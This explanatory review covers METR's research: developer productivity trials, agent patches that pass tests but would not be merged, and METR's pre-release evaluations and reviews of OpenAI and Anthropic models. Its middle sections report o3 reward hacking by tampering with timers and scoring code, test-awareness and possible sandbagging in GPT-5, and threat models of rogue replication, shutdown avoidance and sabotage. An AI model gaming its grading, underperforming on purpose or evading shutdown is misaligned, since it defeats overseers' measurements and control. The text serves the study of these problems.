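Becker and colleagues wrote that their results do not show that AI fails to speed up most developers, that it is unhelpful in other kinds of work, or that future models would not help the same developers. They also did not rule out that people could use existing tools better. In a note on science communication, METR (2025) explained that it had thought hard about how to present a surprising result that readers were likely to misinterpret.

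News outlets varied in how much they qualified the result. A Reuters headline, linked from METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), referred to "some experienced software developers". The Register's headline, *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they're faster*, referred only to "developers". Fortune compared the trial to a race between a tortoise without AI and an overconfident hare with it, and presented it as a challenge to the idea that AI makes workplaces more efficient.

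The error in the developers' estimates has wider implications than the slowdown itself. They had used the tools on their own work for many hours and were still off by 39 percentage points about the effect. Other developers could also be wrong about how much time AI saves them, even where it does save time.

### Code that passes tests but is not finished

The slowdown seems to conflict with METR's time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, so one might expect it to save time on issues that take an hour or two. Part of the explanation is that the horizon is based on how long tasks take a newcomer, while the trial's developers had years of experience with their projects. METR also suspected that automatic scoring was counting unfinished work as success.

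METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested this on 18 issues from two of the projects in the trial. The issues had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them alone, without seeing the tests that the original programmers had written. It passed those tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). This is close to what its time horizon would suggest, so the issues do not seem to have been much harder than METR's usual tasks.

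Researchers then reviewed 15 of the agent's attempts by hand, and none was ready to merge. Four had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar checks. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job.

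This shows how an agent can do well on a benchmark and still leave a lot of work for a person, but it does not fully explain the slowdown. Across all 15 attempts, the estimated repair time was 42 minutes, well under 1.3 hours. If the estimates were right and repair were the only work left for developers, handing these issues to the agent would have saved time. But developers also have to write prompts, read the code and decide whether it is worth fixing. The estimates were also rough, and the people who made them were not the original programmers. The agent might have done better with a more elaborate scaffold or in projects with lower standards.

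In March 2026 METR followed up with a study in which project maintainers reviewed patches that had passed the automatic grader of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports. The study's main finding is its title, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

### The follow-up that lost its control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were increasingly using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers working on 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) reported that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

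Both intervals include zero, but METR's main concern was that the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding issues that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. A trial that leaves out such issues will underestimate the time AI saves. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

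The remaining tasks had problems too. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "very weak evidence" for how much.

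The estimate for the original group went from 19% more time with AI tools for all 16 developers to 18% less for the ten who returned. People have misreported this result in opposite directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrected posts which claimed that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, states that the estimate for the original group was essentially unchanged.

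An outside analysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer who seemed to benefit most. If the tasks missing from the data resembled those where developers had expected large savings, the true average would be higher than 6%. But the analysis cannot show how AI would have done on tasks that nobody submitted, such as the 20-hour ones.

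METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving developers fixed tasks so that they cannot hold any back. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or none. That would stop developers from choosing tasks based on whether they might lose access to AI, but even more of them might refuse to join. METR has also explored estimating the effect from coding agent transcripts.

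In the meantime, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, between February and April 2026. According to Clawdbytes' *Measuring the self-reported impact of early 2026 AI on tech worker productivity* (2026), the median respondent thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, compared with about 1.3 times in March 2025, and expected this to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. In March 2025 the first trial was under way, and its developers also thought AI was helping them, while the measurements showed a slowdown. METR surveyed different people and asked about value as well as speed, so the two results do not contradict each other, but the trial is a reason to treat the survey's numbers with caution.

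## METR's tests of o3, Claude 4 and GPT-5, and its part in policy

METR also tested individual models in 2025, some of them before release. Its April report on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini mostly described what the models could do. In its August report on GPT-5, METR used such measurements as one step in an argument about whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe.

### o3 and o4-mini

METR had 15 days to test early versions of o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI shared some of its internal results. According to the system card, OpenAI's report on the models' safety tests, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. Both did better than other public models and than METR's earlier trend had predicted. METR's time-horizon paper later listed around 110 minutes for o3, but the April figure came from earlier versions of the model.

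METR did not think the results showed a significant catastrophic risk, but it acknowledged that two weeks of testing could establish little. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR had used only simple scaffolds and expected that more effort could produce higher scores. METR added that testing capabilities before release was "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". One reason is that a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but signs might appear only in the model's internal reasoning.

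### Reward hacking

METR found that o3 sometimes cheated by *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is graded instead of doing what was asked. METR detected it in roughly 1% of o3's attempts. In one task, speeding up a calculation on a graphics processor, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. For example, it replaced the timer so that its program appeared to take almost no time.

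In June 2025 METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* described more cases. One of o3's programs found the correct answer inside the running scoring software and returned it. Another redefined "equal" so that any answer would match the right one. METR had seen similar behaviour in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but thought o3 did it substantially more often than earlier models.

o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, METR's varied software tasks, and in about 30% of its runs on the machine-learning research tasks of RE-Bench. On RE-Bench the model could read all of the scoring code, which may have made cheating easier and suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and METR ran them with different scaffolds, so these differences may explain part of the gap.

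METR may also have missed many cases. It checked unusually high scores on RE-Bench by hand, and on HCAST it had Claude 3.7 Sonnet screen the transcripts. To compare the methods, METR tried both on one set of runs by another model. Both found the same two cases, the screening alone found two more, and the check of high scores alone found one more.

Misunderstanding the task does not explain all of o3's cheating. After o3 produced one of these plans, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, METR added an instruction not to cheat, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 runs. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. The scenario was somewhat contrived. On some other tasks, o3 consistently described its hacks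 as acceptable. METR knew of only one case in which a human baseliner cheated in this way, although baseliners were paid more for better scores.

METR thought the immediate harm from the cheating was small, since o3 described its methods openly and the resulting code usually failed in obvious ways. It was more worried that developers might penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, which could train the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggested that developers instead use the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring code and then fix them.

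### Claude 4 and GPT-5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. METR's progress report for that summer lists them under "other evaluations", along with Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4. A comment in tdko's LessWrong thread gives their time horizons as 80 minutes for Opus 4 and 68 minutes for Sonnet 4, a little below o3's. METR appears to have published only capability estimates for the two models when they were new, not a separate risk assessment.

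GPT-5 received much closer study. METR spent three weeks on it before its August release and could read the model's reasoning in some of the tests. As OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains, OpenAI also supplied all the important background information that METR requested. METR considered three *threat models*, or specified routes to serious harm:

- **AI R&D automation:** the model makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, which could lead to very rapid and uncontrolled progress.
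- **Rogue replication:** the model obtains the money and computers it needs to run independently of people, and avoids being shut down.
- **Sabotage:** the model misleads researchers about its abilities or undermines the development of later AI systems.

METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be capable of carrying out any of the three threats. It first cited the model's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, with an interval from about one hour to four and a half hours. This was in line with the long-term trend, and METR judged it far below what the threats would require. The test could also have measured a stronger model, because GPT-5 never solved at least seven of the tasks, and METR was confident that it failed them because it lacked the ability and not because the tasks were faulty.

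The time horizon would be misleading if GPT-5 had deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged". METR screened 789 runs with another model, o4-mini, and found no clear evidence of this. OpenAI also told METR that it had not suppressed the relevant abilities or trained the model directly to hide its reasoning. OpenAI said it knew of no technique that would drastically improve the results, which were consistent with the increase in computing power used for training.

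METR then added a safety margin, expecting its conclusions to hold for a further improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5. The margin was necessary because a developer can use a model internally, and thieves can steal it, well before its release. If METR had found a serious danger in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed.

Sandbagging is the hardest part of this argument to settle. In some runs, GPT-5's reasoning included statements that it was being tested, and the model changed its approach to suit the kind of test. It once correctly identified the METR task it was working on, but in other runs it named the wrong test or organisation. METR accepted that a sufficiently capable model could deliberately undermine its evaluation, but thought that doing so consistently without detection was well beyond GPT-5. This reasoning is slightly circular, since the tests were meant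 to establish how capable GPT-5 was. METR had some separate support from the steady trend and from OpenAI's information, which it had to take on trust.

### Projecting the risk forward

In November, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a newer OpenAI model for programming. METR had defined its safety margin for GPT-5 by the size of a future improvement, which doesn't indicate when such an improvement might arrive. This time it asked what OpenAI's models might be able to do over the next six months.

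The model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR tested how much this depended on its treatment of cheating and of seven tasks that seemed faulty.

| Treatment of the results | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count cheating as failure (main estimate) | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Count cheating as failure, remove the faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
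| Count cheating as success | about 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Count cheating as success, remove the faulty tasks | about 5 hours 15 minutes |

METR found cheating in 14 of 385 runs, but counting those runs as successes raised the time horizon by about 40%. Removing the faulty tasks raised the horizons of GPT-5 and the new model by about the same amount, so the comparison between them hardly changed.

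To project the trend forward, METR randomly resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a possible horizon for the new model and a possible growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days before the release. It then extrapolated every sample to April 2026 and took the value that only 2.5% of them exceeded, 13 hours 25 minutes, as the upper bound.

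A simpler calculation shows how cautious METR's bound was. April was about five months away, and the 60 days add another two. Over those seven months, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to 5 hours 24 minutes if it doubled every seven months, or to about nine hours if it doubled every four. METR's bound is higher because it also allows for faster growth and for a starting estimate that was too low. METR used 20 hours as its final limit because other reasonable methods might give a higher figure.

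METR then argued that even a 20-hour horizon would not be dangerous. To make researchers ten times as fast, an AI system must leave them with no more than a tenth of the work they did before. METR estimated that, at least in some areas, checking, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. A tenfold speedup would therefore require almost full automation, with very little checking. But METR expected 80% horizons to be about a quarter as long as 50% horizons, so models with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least a fifth of day-long tasks.

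METR also argued that AI agents do worse in messy, real settings than on its tests. As evidence, it cited its trial with open-source developers and agents that could solve hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. Rogue replication would be harder still, because police and fraud investigators would be trying to stop the agent.

The upper bound seems to have held. Smith, in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, reported that METR estimated a horizon of 5.7 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, less than half the bound. Counting runs that exploited the scoring code as successes raised the figure to 13 hours, just below the bound. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also came close, at about 12 hours, but METR had made the projection only for OpenAI.

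The comparison is rough because METR had enlarged its task set by then, and a result for a public model does not show what OpenAI was using internally. The original tasks could also hardly have measured a model at the bound. When METR combined the best result any agent had achieved on each task, the composite agent had a horizon of only about ten hours.

### How independent METR was

The November report left out most of the sabotage threat model. METR had found it hard to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover, and thought a convincing assessment might need much closer cooperation with the developer. METR listed what OpenAI had told it about the model's training and internal use, and said it had assumed these statements were true without verifying them. OpenAI had also given it confidential information to support the 20-hour limit, so readers could not check that part of the argument.

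METR also had little time. On November 12, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and said METR should ideally repeat the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. Both sides informally understood that this review was only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

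METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading developers, so payment is a smaller concern. But it needs the developers' permission to do much of this work.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic, which could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges quoted METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre which also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a company might not be allowed to audit it. The ties do not show that any of METR's findings were wrong, and METR has criticized Anthropic in public. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR's access has depended on agreements with the companies.

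### Reviewing Anthropic's own arguments

METR took on a different role with Anthropic, checking the company's own argument about risk. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might carry out sabotage that contributed to a catastrophe, and argued that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic shared drafts with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), including material it had removed from the public version.

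METR did not always accept these arguments. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's size and wording, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

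Anthropic usually kept some control over what METR could publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the company's August 2026 report. Anthropic could have removed any passage or vetoed the whole review, but did neither. However, the reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from.

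That autumn, Anthropic began giving a METR team much deeper access, similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the team examined results from unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

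METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that the full evidence made a stronger case than the public part. That may be right, but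 METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know that something important is missing, an improvement on the 2025 arrangement with OpenAI, but they still cannot judge it for themselves.

METR also used its access to question one of Anthropic's judgments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

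### Influence on companies and governments

METR's clearest influence has been on companies' safety policies. Early on, it developed an approach in which developers plan stronger safeguards for when their models reach certain measured abilities. According to METR, many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. In March 2025, METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compared these policies. The comparison made each company's promises easier to see, but that does not mean any company changed its policy as a result.

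According to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR continued to help companies write their policies and advised OpenAI on assessing the risks of a model called gpt-oss-120b. Its staff also contributed to two standards. STREAM sets out what companies should publish about their safety tests, starting with those for chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, which were the weak points of METR's own agreement with OpenAI.

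The same report set out a plan to assess whole companies, because reports on single models can miss risks from how a developer uses AI internally. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions.

It is harder to show that METR changed a decision about releasing a model. OpenAI described METR's results in its system cards for o3 and GPT-5, but gave other reasons for the decisions it explained there. OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the company's own tests and found that o3 did not reach OpenAI's "High" risk level. OpenAI applied extra safeguards to GPT-5 as a precaution against biological and chemical misuse, which METR did not assess.

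METR also has formal ties to governments. The European AI Office pays it for technical advice on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI, and the UK's AI Security Institute partners with it and funds it. These roles let METR advise officials directly, but in describing them METR does not name any rule or government decision that changed as a result.
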